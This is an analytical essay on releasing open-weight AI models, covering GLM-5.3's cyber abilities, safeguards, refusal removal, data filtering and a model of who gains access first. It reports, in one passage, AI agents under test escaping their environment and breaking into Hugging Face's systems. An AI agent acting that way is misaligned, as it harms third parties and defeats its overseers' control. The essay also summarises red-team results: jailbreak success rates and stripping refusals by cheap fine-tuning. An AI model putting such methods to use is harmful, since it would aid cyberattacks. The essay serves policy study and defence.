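Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, which created much of the danger. The education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that the model's ability to exploit flaws grew more than Z.ai had intended. Z.ai made all of these gains by training GLM-5.2 further, without building a new model. A developer may therefore find out how dangerous its model is only shortly before release, after it has paid to develop it.

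The delay was a real precaution with three weaknesses:

- Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing. A bad result in the second week would have forced the company to break a public promise or to release the weights anyway.
- The delay covered only the full model. In the same period, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which is less than half the size. In a later test by Anthropic, the smaller model turned a known browser flaw into a working attack.
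- It was short. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and they have set no date for lifting the requirement.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch within days by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Only a year earlier, OpenAI had found in its own test that the best models were far from that level.

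### How often GLM-5.3's safeguards failed

Six weeks after the launch, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of the finished safeguards. The testers tried three simple techniques for getting the model to help with cyberattacks in a simulated setting. The least effective worked 64% of the time and the most effective worked every time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

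Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that the team tried each technique 50 times and that the third succeeded 92% of the time. The two most effective techniques are impossible on Claude because Anthropic hosts it and doesn't give users the access those techniques require. This explains much of Claude's better result. The 64% figure is better evidence of the quality of Z.ai's safeguards, because any user of either model can try that technique, and Claude refused.

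When no such technique was used, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. This suggests an improvement on GLM-5.2, although SaferAI's tasks were more ambiguous and the two results aren't directly comparable. Fasano and colleagues still describe the model as released without "meaningful safeguards". As Vonk points out, Anthropic profits from the idea that closed models are safer, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Even so, the phrase is fair if a meaningful safeguard has to work against someone who is trying to get past it, but too harsh if it only has to affect what most users see.

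Z.ai's two weeks of work therefore seem to have produced a model that refused most direct requests, but people who tried to get around the refusals usually succeeded. A longer delay might not have helped much, since no one has found a way to make a model refuse reliably once its weights are published.

### Moonshot's filtering and Meta's reversals

Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

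Moonshot removed some of its new model's hacking ability for safety and disclosed how much, which a company in a pure race to the bottom wouldn't do. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal. The precaution took away about a sixth of one generation's increase in hacking ability, so the release still left someone who wanted to misuse a Moonshot model much better off.

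Meta's record is harder to interpret. The company was the best-known Western supporter of open weights until it turned away from them in 2025. In a letter that July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. Meta announced its return to open release in August 2026 and released Muse Spark Open in October.

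Neither Meta's move away from open weights nor its return fits a simple theory. Its Llama 4 models already trailed the leaders in 2025, and trailing labs are supposed to gain most from openness. If safety was the main reason for turning away, the return is puzzling, because models had become much more dangerous in the meantime. Either Meta had changed its mind about the danger, as Zuckerberg's 2026 essay in favour of wide access might suggest, or other considerations, possibly competition from Chinese open-weight models, had come to outweigh it.

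### Refusals

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model without the developer's filters or account bans, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves. The most common kind is refusal training, in which the developer gives the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests takes away almost none of its measured ability. The model can still do what it refuses to do, so the refusals are cheap to remove. The retrained gpt-oss refused almost no harmful requests, and its general ability was intact. Anthropic's researchers reduced GLM-5.3's refusals of clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and its answers to science questions were as good as before. According to Vonk, the computing cost about $4,400, and the researchers estimated that an experienced team could do it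 for about $1,200.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data eroded a model's safeguards. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service may therefore make it less cautious without noticing.

The main drawback of refusals is that they block legitimate users. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it instead used GLM-5.2, which refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. Refusals strict enough to stop attackers will often stop defenders too, because a model receives only the request and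 can't check who sent it.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which requires good data and much more training than recovering hidden knowledge would.

The best evidence for filtering training data comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without text related to biological threats. The filtered models still did poorly on that subject after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times what other safeguards had withstood. Filtering did not measurably reduce their performance in unrelated subjects. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the request included it, for example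 in results from a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what information to look for.

OpenAI had less success with a weaker measure. For gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the halving. This isn't surprising, because a fact that appears in a thousand documents still appears in about five hundred after halving. Partial filtering doesn't seem to work, and thorough filtering is likely to remove some knowledge that medical researchers want. Wallace and colleagues suggested that if halving the data did so little harm to the model, an attacker might not gain much by adding biology data back.

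Filtering should work less well for cybersecurity than for biology. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological attack is specialised, and few people need it for anything else. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading code closely and noticing where it could fail. Models learn these skills by practice as well as by reading. GLM-5.3 improved through practice on coding and security tasks, and no filter on documents would have prevented that. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high score after filtering fits this explanation. To make a model bad at hacking, a developer might have to make it worse at programming, and many customers pay for the model's programming ability.

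### Resistance to later training

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to restore a dangerous ability and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. Ideally, others could still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that safeguards of this kind withstood hundreds of steps of training meant to remove them, though the models lost some general knowledge. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined that method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the tests sometimes made the safeguards fail.

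The developer has to prepare for every method an attacker might use, including methods nobody has invented yet, because an attacker who has the weights can try as often as money allows and needs to succeed only once. If a safeguard survives the attacks its developer tried, that is weak evidence that it will survive the ones the developer didn't think of. This kind of safeguard is so far the least reliable way to protect weights, though it would be the most useful if it worked, because it could leave the model's knowledge available to honest users.

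### Separating dangerous knowledge

In modular training, the developer steers dangerous material into one part of the model and deletes that part before publishing the weights. The developer can keep the complete version for customers it has checked.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a small model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia, using ordinary biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After they deleted the biology part, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did for a model that had learned biology normally and then been trained to suppress it. Sorting mistakes also do less harm in this approach than in filtering. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it like any other, whereas in modular training much of what the model learns from a missed document tends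 to end up in the part the developer later deletes.

The published version loses some useful knowledge close to the deleted subject, as it would with filtering. The method also may not work in a model thousands of times larger, where dangerous skills may depend on many general ones. Hacking would probably be hard to separate for the same reason it is hard to filter.

Modular training is more promising commercially. A company that filters its data removes an ability for everyone, including customers who would pay for it. With modular training, it could sell the complete model to hospitals or security firms and publish a version without that ability, so the precaution would cost it less. Under the commons argument, lowering this cost matters more than persuading companies to care about strangers, because a company will take a cheap enough precaution even if it bears only a small share of the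 harm. However, the company would have to protect the complete weights from theft.

### Whether removable safeguards deter casual misuse

Developers can reply that an imperfect safeguard is still worth having. A person who asks a model for something harmful on impulse may give up when it refuses, and GLM-5.3 refused more than nine in ten such requests. Many people also use open-weight models through companies that host the original version, so they get its refusals whether they want them or not.

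This reply is right about the number of incidents, but the amount of harm prevented depends on who gives up. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with something harmful and 950 of them give up when it refuses. If all 1,000 would have done equal harm, the refusals prevent 95% of it. But if the 50 who persist are more capable and would have done 90% of the harm, the refusals prevent at most 10%. The first calculation may be close to the truth for harassment or petty fraud, but the second is more realistic for biological weapons or attacks on hospitals, because those take persistence even with a model's help.

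The lock comparison is also misleading because a burglar has to pick every lock separately, but once one person has removed a model's safeguards, everyone else can download the result. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release, according to Vonk. Only one person therefore has to pay the $4,400, and casual users pay nothing. They would still need data-centre equipment to run a model of that size, or a company willing to host the modified version. For the largest models, the hardware requirement probably deters casual misuse more than the refusals do. Little stops a casual user from choosing a modified copy of a model that runs on a desktop computer.

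A new model's refusals also matter only for things that older models can't do. If GLM-5.3 refuses a request, the user can try GLM-5.2, which is still available. Adding good refusals in 2027 won't make up for a lack of them in June 2026, except for abilities that didn't exist then.

Removable safeguards are still worth including, since they take little effort to add and prevent some harm. But they are a poor reason to release a model that would be too dangerous without them. A developer deciding whether to publish should assume, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that the refusals will be gone within a week.

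### Race to the bottom or norm of testing

Z.ai later helped write rules for releases like its own. It published the framework by Tse and colleagues in 2026 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework builds on an existing set of safety procedures for frontier models and proposes replacements for the steps that assume a developer can still control its model after release. It applies only to open-weight models near the frontier in dangerous fields, so it wouldn't affect most releases.

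Under the framework, a developer estimates risk by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should trigger precautions at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't rely on later controls to limit the risk. The principle is sensible, and a leading developer of open-weight models endorses it. But the reverse happened in the summer of 2026, when closed models with strong cyber abilities had tighter restrictions than the open-weight GLM-5.3. The framework is voluntary and isn't presented as a definitive answer on how to balance openness against safety.

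In these cases, precautions grew between 2025 and 2026. Within a few months, Z.ai went from almost no refusals to a delayed release and a framework, and Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test where developers usually want a higher one. In a simple race to the bottom, precautions would have shrunk, especially since competition among Chinese developers was intense. A norm seems to be emerging that a company should test a powerful open-weight model for dangerous abilities and say something about the results.

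Fear of regulation may partly explain these precautions. The Trump administration was considering restrictions on open models when Z.ai announced its delay, and a company that wants to keep publishing weights has good reason to look responsible. If so, the precautions might disappear once the threat of regulation does, but they would also suggest that outside pressure works.

The precautions also required little sacrifice. OpenAI's test might have cost a few million dollars, Z.ai lost two weeks, and Moonshot's model lost some hacking ability that most customers don't need. The commons argument is consistent with companies taking such precautions, especially when doing so also improves their reputation or their relations with a government. It makes a prediction only about precautions that require a large sacrifice, above all withholding a model that is ready, popular and dangerous. None of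 the four companies is known to have tested a model that it meant to publish, found it too dangerous and kept the weights for that reason.

It has therefore become normal for developers to test models for dangers that they ignored a few years ago, but not to halt a release because of what they find. The models they release are becoming dangerous faster than the precautions are improving. Whether that leads to serious harm depends largely on what defenders can do with the same models.

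## Whether wide access leads to a stable balance

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for expecting defenders to keep up. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that people and institutions with competing interests check one another, provided that none has far better tools than the rest. The essay is about superintelligence, or AI beyond human capacity, but he applies the same reasoning to the models companies are releasing now.

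### Zuckerberg's case

Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win cases that deserved to fail. If everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford a much better lawyer than the other. Likewise, if only one person had superhuman hacking skills, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to repair systems everywhere.

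Zuckerberg also expects defenders to have an advantage because they will have more computing power. In a free society, people own tools that can do harm, and the police and the army keep order because they have more weapons and better information. Similarly, a bank and a thief might download the same weights, but the bank could run a thousand copies to look for flaws while the thief runs one. He also proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with technical staff, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. The best form of his claim is that wide access is stable if defenders start with more resources and some warning.

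The argument for wide access also rests on the danger of concentrated control. A criminal with a widely available model faces millions of people who have the same model, but if one company or government alone controlled a far stronger one, perhaps nobody could resist it effectively or take the model away. Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks that others discuss. Mike Masnick, one of his critics, agrees with him about concentrated power and open weights in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), but writes that Zuckerberg seems to have discovered the problem just as Meta fell behind in AI.

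However, most of this is an argument for wide access, which doesn't always require published weights. Everyone could have the superintelligent lawyer through a free app. Publishing the weights adds protection against the developer, which could otherwise change the lawyer, raise its price or take it away. Meta doesn't treat balance as a reason to publish everything. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta cited security and performance as reasons for keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Zuckerberg also promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, which implies that some models might fail them.

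Equal access to models also leaves other inequalities in place. Goodman (2026) argues in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that control over computing power is as strong a tool of domination as secret weights. According to *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), Meta is one of five companies that own two thirds of the world's computing power. Zuckerberg's argument depends on defenders having much more computing power than attackers, but the organisations with the most are also the ones whose power he wants to limit. A small hospital gains little from their data centres unless these organisations choose to help it or it can pay them.

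Zuckerberg acknowledges that the balance could fail even with wide access if one lab's AI began to improve itself. It might then get a hundred times more out of the same electricity and outweigh everyone else combined. He hopes that several labs would reach this point together and devote most of their computing power to their users' goals. Neither is certain, and publishing the weights of weaker models wouldn't ensure either.

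### What he says about biology

Zuckerberg does not claim that equal tools would produce a balance in biology. He writes that biological and chemical risks call for "additional humility" because there are few precedents for judging how likely they are. He says people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, but this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He adds that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge.

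In the meantime, he wants developers to keep reducing these risks in their models. He wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge. Over the long term, he thinks faster science is the answer to risks from scientific discovery.

Biology is therefore only a partial exception. Zuckerberg doesn't propose keeping scientific abilities from the public, but the protections he lists (safer models, control of materials and better medicine) don't consist of ordinary people checking one another. If a stranger uses a model to make something infectious, having the same model doesn't protect people the way having an attacker's hacking tool might.

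The promise to adjust after harmful examples emerge is a particular problem for open weights, because nobody can recall released weights and a new strategy would affect only later models. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026), Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that nobody can correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with Meta, but the objection is sound regardless.

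### Billions of players

Zuckerberg had published a shorter version of the argument in the *Wall Street Journal* in late July. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute responded in *Balance of terror* (Open Forum, 2026), calling a stable balance "far from assured". He notes that Cold War strategists spent whole careers working out how two nuclear powers could avoid destroying each other, while Zuckerberg's proposal would involve 8.3 billion people. Wroe is even less sure that the world could reach such a balance without first suffering a period of serious damage, which might permanently prevent the good future Zuckerberg predicts.

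Whether wide access is stable depends on how much harm each person can do, as well as on how many people have access. Billions of people can get knives and matches, and most societies remain stable, because one person with a knife can hurt only a few people and usually gets caught. The number of people matters more when one person can do enormous harm. If one person in ten million wanted to do such harm, a world of 8.3 billion would contain 830 of them. Nuclear deterrence had to work on two governments that both wanted to survive, while a balance among individuals would have to stop nearly all of those 830 people, including the ones who didn't care what happened to themselves.

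Zuckerberg partly shares the worry about the transition, which makes it harder to answer. He expects wide access to make systems "definitively" more secure once AI can verify most of the world's code, and he wants urgent repairs to critical systems before then. But he gives no reason to think that defenders will finish the repairs before dangerous models spread. He also warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead, although he accepts that a lab with a longer lead might safely take more time. His plan therefore depends on defenders doing a lot of work while a model is still in training.

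Wroe also argues that giving the most powerful AI to everyone and reserving it for a small elite are not the only options. He says elected governments could regulate access, and cautious release would let defenders keep up at each step. He adds that if Zuckerberg's strategy needs an exception for biology, it can't be very reliable for cybersecurity. That does not necessarily follow, because a balance could hold in one field and fail in another if defence works differently in each. But supporters of wide access would then have to make their case separately for each field.

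A balance among users also wouldn't end competition among developers. Yank-Jacobs argues that Meta has become capable enough to put pressure on its rivals, which may fall behind if they keep safeguards that Meta doesn't use. In September, Zuckerberg argued that markets already give AI companies good incentives to keep their products under control, but the commons problem remains because most victims of misuse aren't the company's customers.

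### What a stable balance requires

In the lawyer example, two equally brilliant lawyers produce justice only because of how courts work. Each side has time to answer before the judge decides. The judge knows who the parties are and can punish one that cheats. The loser can usually appeal and rarely loses more than was in dispute. For wide access to dangerous AI to be stable, defence must work about as fast as attack, others must be able to identify and deter attackers, and any single failure must do limited harm.

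The balance may depend on how often new models arrive. Suppose each new generation reveals a batch of software flaws, which attackers need one week to exploit and defenders need five weeks to repair. Systems are then vulnerable for four weeks per generation. That is about 15% of the time if a new generation arrives every 26 weeks, and half the time if one arrives every eight weeks.

If AI makes both sides five times faster, the vulnerable period falls from four weeks to less than one, as Zuckerberg would hope. But if AI speeds up only the attackers, perhaps because repairs have to wait for people to test and install them, the period grows to almost five weeks. Giving both sides the same tools can therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on what slows each side down.

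The threat of punishment deters a crime when the expected penalty outweighs the gain. If a theft brings in $10,000 and the police catch one thief in a hundred, the penalty has to be worse for the thief than losing $1 million. Better models might help the police find thieves, or help thieves hide.

Zuckerberg wants developers to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. Developers can do this only while the attacker uses their service, so it does little to identify people who misuse downloaded weights. He also wants personal AI agents to have a private mode that even Meta can't look into, which would hide much of the same evidence on hosted services. And some attackers can't be deterred, either because a foreign government protects them or because they don't expect to survive.

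**Limited harm.** People and institutions that check one another mostly correct mistakes after they happen. Suppose defenders stop 99.99% of a million attacks a year, so that a hundred succeed. If each does $1 million of damage, the total is $100 million, which a large economy can easily absorb. But if just one of them kills a million people, the same defence has failed terribly, and the lessons learned afterwards don't make up for the deaths.

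### Who gets the capability first

The calculations so far compare attackers and defenders who already have the model. A developer deciding whether to release also has to ask who would get the capability anyway. Commey built a mathematical model of this question, with three groups of people:

- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its model. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release.
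- **Ordinary defenders**, such as the many people who maintain software and the organisations that depend on it, can also find substitutes but often lack these routes.
- **Casual attackers** have almost no substitutes and gain the capability mainly when it becomes easy to get.

In Commey's baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate of 0.70, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. The chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−rate × *t*). After one year, that is 39% for an adversary and 50% for a defender.

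If the developer releases the weights at once, everyone has the capability from the start. Release therefore adds exactly the chance that someone would otherwise still be without it:

| Time since the decision | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for casual attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 62 points | 70 points | Nearly 100 points |
| One year | 39 points | 50 points | Nearly 100 points |
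| Three years | 6 points | 12 points | Nearly 100 points |

Commey calls the central result access inversion. Developers withhold a model to keep adversaries behind, but if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding puts the adversaries ahead. At the baseline rates, an adversary gets a substitute before a defender does 58% of the time.

The size of the adversaries' advantage depends on how much weight later years get. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, harm a year from now counts about 30% less than harm today. Under restriction, adversaries have the capability for 73% of all future time, weighted in this way, and defenders have it for 67%. Under release, both have it for 100%. Restriction therefore favors adversaries in this example, but only by six percentage points. Release removes that gap by giving adversaries 27 points more access and defenders 33 points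 more, but it also gives casual attackers nearly full access.

This supports half of Zuckerberg's argument, that release narrows the gap between powerful and ordinary actors. But release also raises the total amount of dangerous capability, and a smaller gap doesn't guarantee less harm.

### How much weight each group gets

To reach a verdict, someone has to decide how much harm defenders would prevent with the capability and how much the attackers would do. Suppose that full access for all defenders prevents harm of *D*, full access for sophisticated adversaries causes harm of *S*, and full access for casual attackers causes harm of *C*. After one year, release is better on this count if

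0.50 × *D* > 0.39 × *S* + *C*.

Commey also adds any irreversible losses to the right-hand side. Leaving those out, the verdict changes easily:

| *D* | *S* | *C* | Harm prevented | Harm added | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.4 | Release |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | Withhold |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.8 | Withhold |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 14.9 | 13.9 | Release |

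When defenders and adversaries use the capability equally well, release is better only if casual attackers can do less than about 11% as much harm as defenders can prevent. Even with no casual attackers, release is worse if adversaries do about 28% more harm than defenders prevent. In the last row, release is better despite a great deal of casual misuse because defenders are very effective.

Two people could therefore agree on every rate in Commey's model and still disagree about release. One might choose a high *D* because they are thinking of software flaws and expect thousands of independent programmers to fix problems that no single company would find. The other might be thinking of biological weapons and choose a high *C*, because a few people with no previous access could do irreparable harm.

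### The threshold above which release wins

Commey also works out how the verdict changes as adversaries get better at finding substitutes. Let the total harm they would do with permanent access be 100, discounted as before. Let *B* be the net benefit of the other effects of release, which includes help to defenders and ordinary users, minus casual misuse and irreversible losses.

Withholding the model can't prevent all 100, because adversaries eventually find a substitute. If they do so at a rate of *s* a year and the discount rate is *r*, withholding prevents

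100 × *r* / (*s* + *r*).

With *r* at 0.35, this is 64 if adversaries take five years on average, 27 at the baseline rate, and 8 if they take three months. Release is better when *B* is larger than the harm that withholding would prevent. Rearranging gives the threshold, which is the rate at which the two choices are equally good:

*s** = *r* × (100 − *B*) / *B*.

If *B* is 40, the threshold is about 0.53 a year, or an average wait of 23 months. Baseline adversaries are faster than this, so release is better. If *B* is 20, the threshold rises to 1.4 a year, or an average wait of less than nine months, and withholding is better because baseline adversaries are slower than that.

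For some values of *B*, there is no threshold. If *B* is above 100, release is always better. If *B* is negative, which could happen when casual misuse is severe, withholding is better however quickly adversaries find a substitute, because release would do more harm than good even if it gave them nothing new. The common argument that dangerous governments will get the technology anyway is therefore incomplete. It shows that *s* is high, but release is better only if *B* is also positive.

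Commey considers the extreme case of a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the weights then leaves that state's capability unchanged and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding can still be right if release would enable enough casual attackers or carry a large enough risk of an irreversible loss.

### When the inversion disappears

Adversaries may not find substitutes faster than defenders. Commey gives an example in which adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at a rate of 1.5. After one year, release adds 82 percentage points to the adversaries' chance of having the capability and 22 to the defenders', so adversaries gain 3.7 times as much. This might apply if large companies and public agencies could easily get access to closed models while criminals struggled to. A developer can also make this situation more likely by giving more defenders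 access and guarding its weights better.

A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Suppose adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5 a year, but get five times as much use from the model. Release then adds about 0.68 units of useful capability for adversaries after a year and 0.61 for defenders, so adversaries gain more even though they find substitutes faster.

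Defenders also need time to put a model to use. In a variation, Commey gives everyone the weights on the same day but lets each side take a different amount of time to start using them. Immediate release with safeguards then beats early access for selected defenders only if ordinary defenders can use the weights effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries can, which is the speed condition again. With a large model, adversaries who can rent a cluster may be faster than a hospital with two IT staff.

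Hugging Face did respond quickly to the break-in of July 2026, and Zuckerberg cites its response in favour of open models. Commey recounts that the company used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, without sending the evidence to anyone else. Open weights were clearly valuable there, but they helped a company with many AI specialists recover from an attack, which is weaker evidence that wide access would prevent attacks on everyone else.

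### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can give a model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later, a policy that Commey calls a defender-first window. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos but did not promise to publish the weights.

The window works if a defender has protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. Let *m* be the rate at which selected defenders finish deploying protection, *s* the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and *w* the length of the window in years.

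The chance that neither side has succeeded by time *t* is e^(−*mt*) × e^(−*st*), or e^(−(*m*+*s*)*t*). If neither has, the chance that the defender finishes in the next brief moment is *m* times the length of that moment. Adding up these chances from the start of the window to its end gives

*m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m*+*s*)*w*)).

The first factor is the chance that the defender succeeds before the adversary if the window never closes. The second is the chance that at least one of them succeeds before the window closes.

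With illustrative values of *m* = 2 (defenders need six months on average) and a window *w* of half a year, and with *s* at its baseline of 0.95, the first factor is 0.68 and the second is 0.77. Defenders are therefore ready first about 52% of the time. The adversary is ready first in 25% of cases, and in the remaining 23% neither is ready when the weights become public.

| Defenders' average deployment time | Length of window | Chance that it works |
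| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | Two weeks | 7% |
| Six months | Six months | 52% |
| Six months | One year | 64% |
| Six months | No end | 68% |
| Three months | Six months | 74% |

Deploying protection twice as fast improves the defenders' chance more than doubling the window does. If deployment takes six months, the defenders fail about a third of the time even with an endless window, because some adversaries find a substitute before deployment is finished. Money for testing and installing repairs may therefore help more than another few months of secrecy. Commey suggests tying the release to milestones, such as tested repairs and the number of important systems they cover, instead of to a date.

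The two-week row matches Z.ai's delay before it published GLM-5.3. If deployment took six months, a typical defender could do little in that time. A security team with its staff and software already in place might need only days, so the delay could have helped the partners Z.ai chose but been almost useless to everyone else.

The share of vulnerable systems that defenders with early access cover matters as much as how quickly they repair them. The 52% applies to one typical defender with early access. If the selected defenders look after half of the vulnerable systems, the window protects only about a quarter of all vulnerable systems in time, unless those defenders also share their repairs with the rest. Commey also leaves out leaks, although an adversary might steal the model from any additional recipient.

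### Which policy wins in the simulations

Commey compares four policies in a fuller version of the model, where large capability gaps do disproportionate harm. With the baseline numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years performs best, and immediate release with safeguards is a close second. Permanent restriction is clearly worse, and release with minimal safeguards is worst. The best window is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so its exact length means little.

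Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These figures depend on which combinations Commey chose to try, so they aren't the probabilities that each policy is right. Permanent restriction was best in 8% of cases when the ranges of assumptions were narrower and in 32% when they were wider.

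In Commey's model, permanent restriction was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least casual misuse and in 38% of those with the most. The adversaries' speed made less difference. Restriction was best in 25% of combinations in the quarter with the slowest adversaries and 13% in the quarter with the fastest. The number of new attackers and the harm they do can matter more in the model than what China or organised criminals could obtain anyway, which is the subject of much of the public argument.

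### What the model leaves out

The rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are assumptions, as are the values for harm and benefit. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each side takes to find a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how much harm newly enabled attackers would do. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that open release benefits ordinary users more than restriction does.

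Commey treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, but a somewhat weaker model might still let an attacker complete part of an attack. The analysis also covers a single release whose benefits continue indefinitely, whereas developers face the decision again every few months with a stronger model, and a release may affect what their rivals do next.

The assumption that each group finds substitutes independently fits late 2026 least well. One of the most likely substitutes is a rival's open-weight model, which becomes available to adversaries, defenders and casual attackers on the same day. If everyone knows a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, a release today affects who has the capability only during those six months. It adds nothing to anyone's chance of having the capability a year from now, so the 39, 50 and nearly 100 points in the one-year row all fall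 to zero.

The value of a head start also changes when a rival's release is predictable. If adversaries have to wait for that release, defenders who need six months on average have a 63% chance of finishing first, compared with 52% if adversaries might find a substitute at any time. But a head start of more than six months doesn't help defenders further, because the rival's release comes then.

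## How far the comparison with Linux holds

Linux gives supporters of open weights a precedent for expecting openness to help defenders. It is a free operating system whose source code has been public since 1991. Most web servers now run it, and so do most phones, because Google built Android on it.

In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries recalls pitching Linux for the company Red Hat to system administrators who told him that only proprietary systems could be secure. He writes that Microsoft's leaders called Linux "communism" and "cancer", and that Microsoft now runs most of its cloud business on it. He expects today's warnings about open models to prove just as wrong.

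In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg compared Meta's Llama models to Linux, which had overtaken many commercial versions of the older system Unix. He predicted that open models would overtake closed ones in the same way, and argued that they would also be safer (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024, *Open-Access AI*). The prediction hasn't come true so far, since the strongest models of late 2026 are closed, but the safety argument still has supporters. Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other signatories wrote in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026 that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

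AI researchers were already borrowing from computer security in 2019. That February, OpenAI held back the full weights of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how supporters of full release also drew their arguments from computer security. These supporters said that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them, and that security through obscurity didn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these claims are often true of software flaws, but that nobody could assume they were true of AI.

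### How openness secures software

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains that hiding a good design can make an attacker's work harder. But relying on this secrecy is a mistake because it gives the owner a false sense of security and keeps out the people who would have reported the weak points.

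With open-source software, the protection comes from a sequence of events:

1. Many people can read the code.
2. One of them notices a flaw and reports it, usually in private at first.
3. The developers write a fix.
4. Users install the fix, often automatically.

Any of these steps can fail. Hall and colleagues cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that openness improves security only if people study the code and the developers fix bugs promptly. Nobody has to do either, and a company that relies on a free program may leave its upkeep to others, which is a commons problem of its own.

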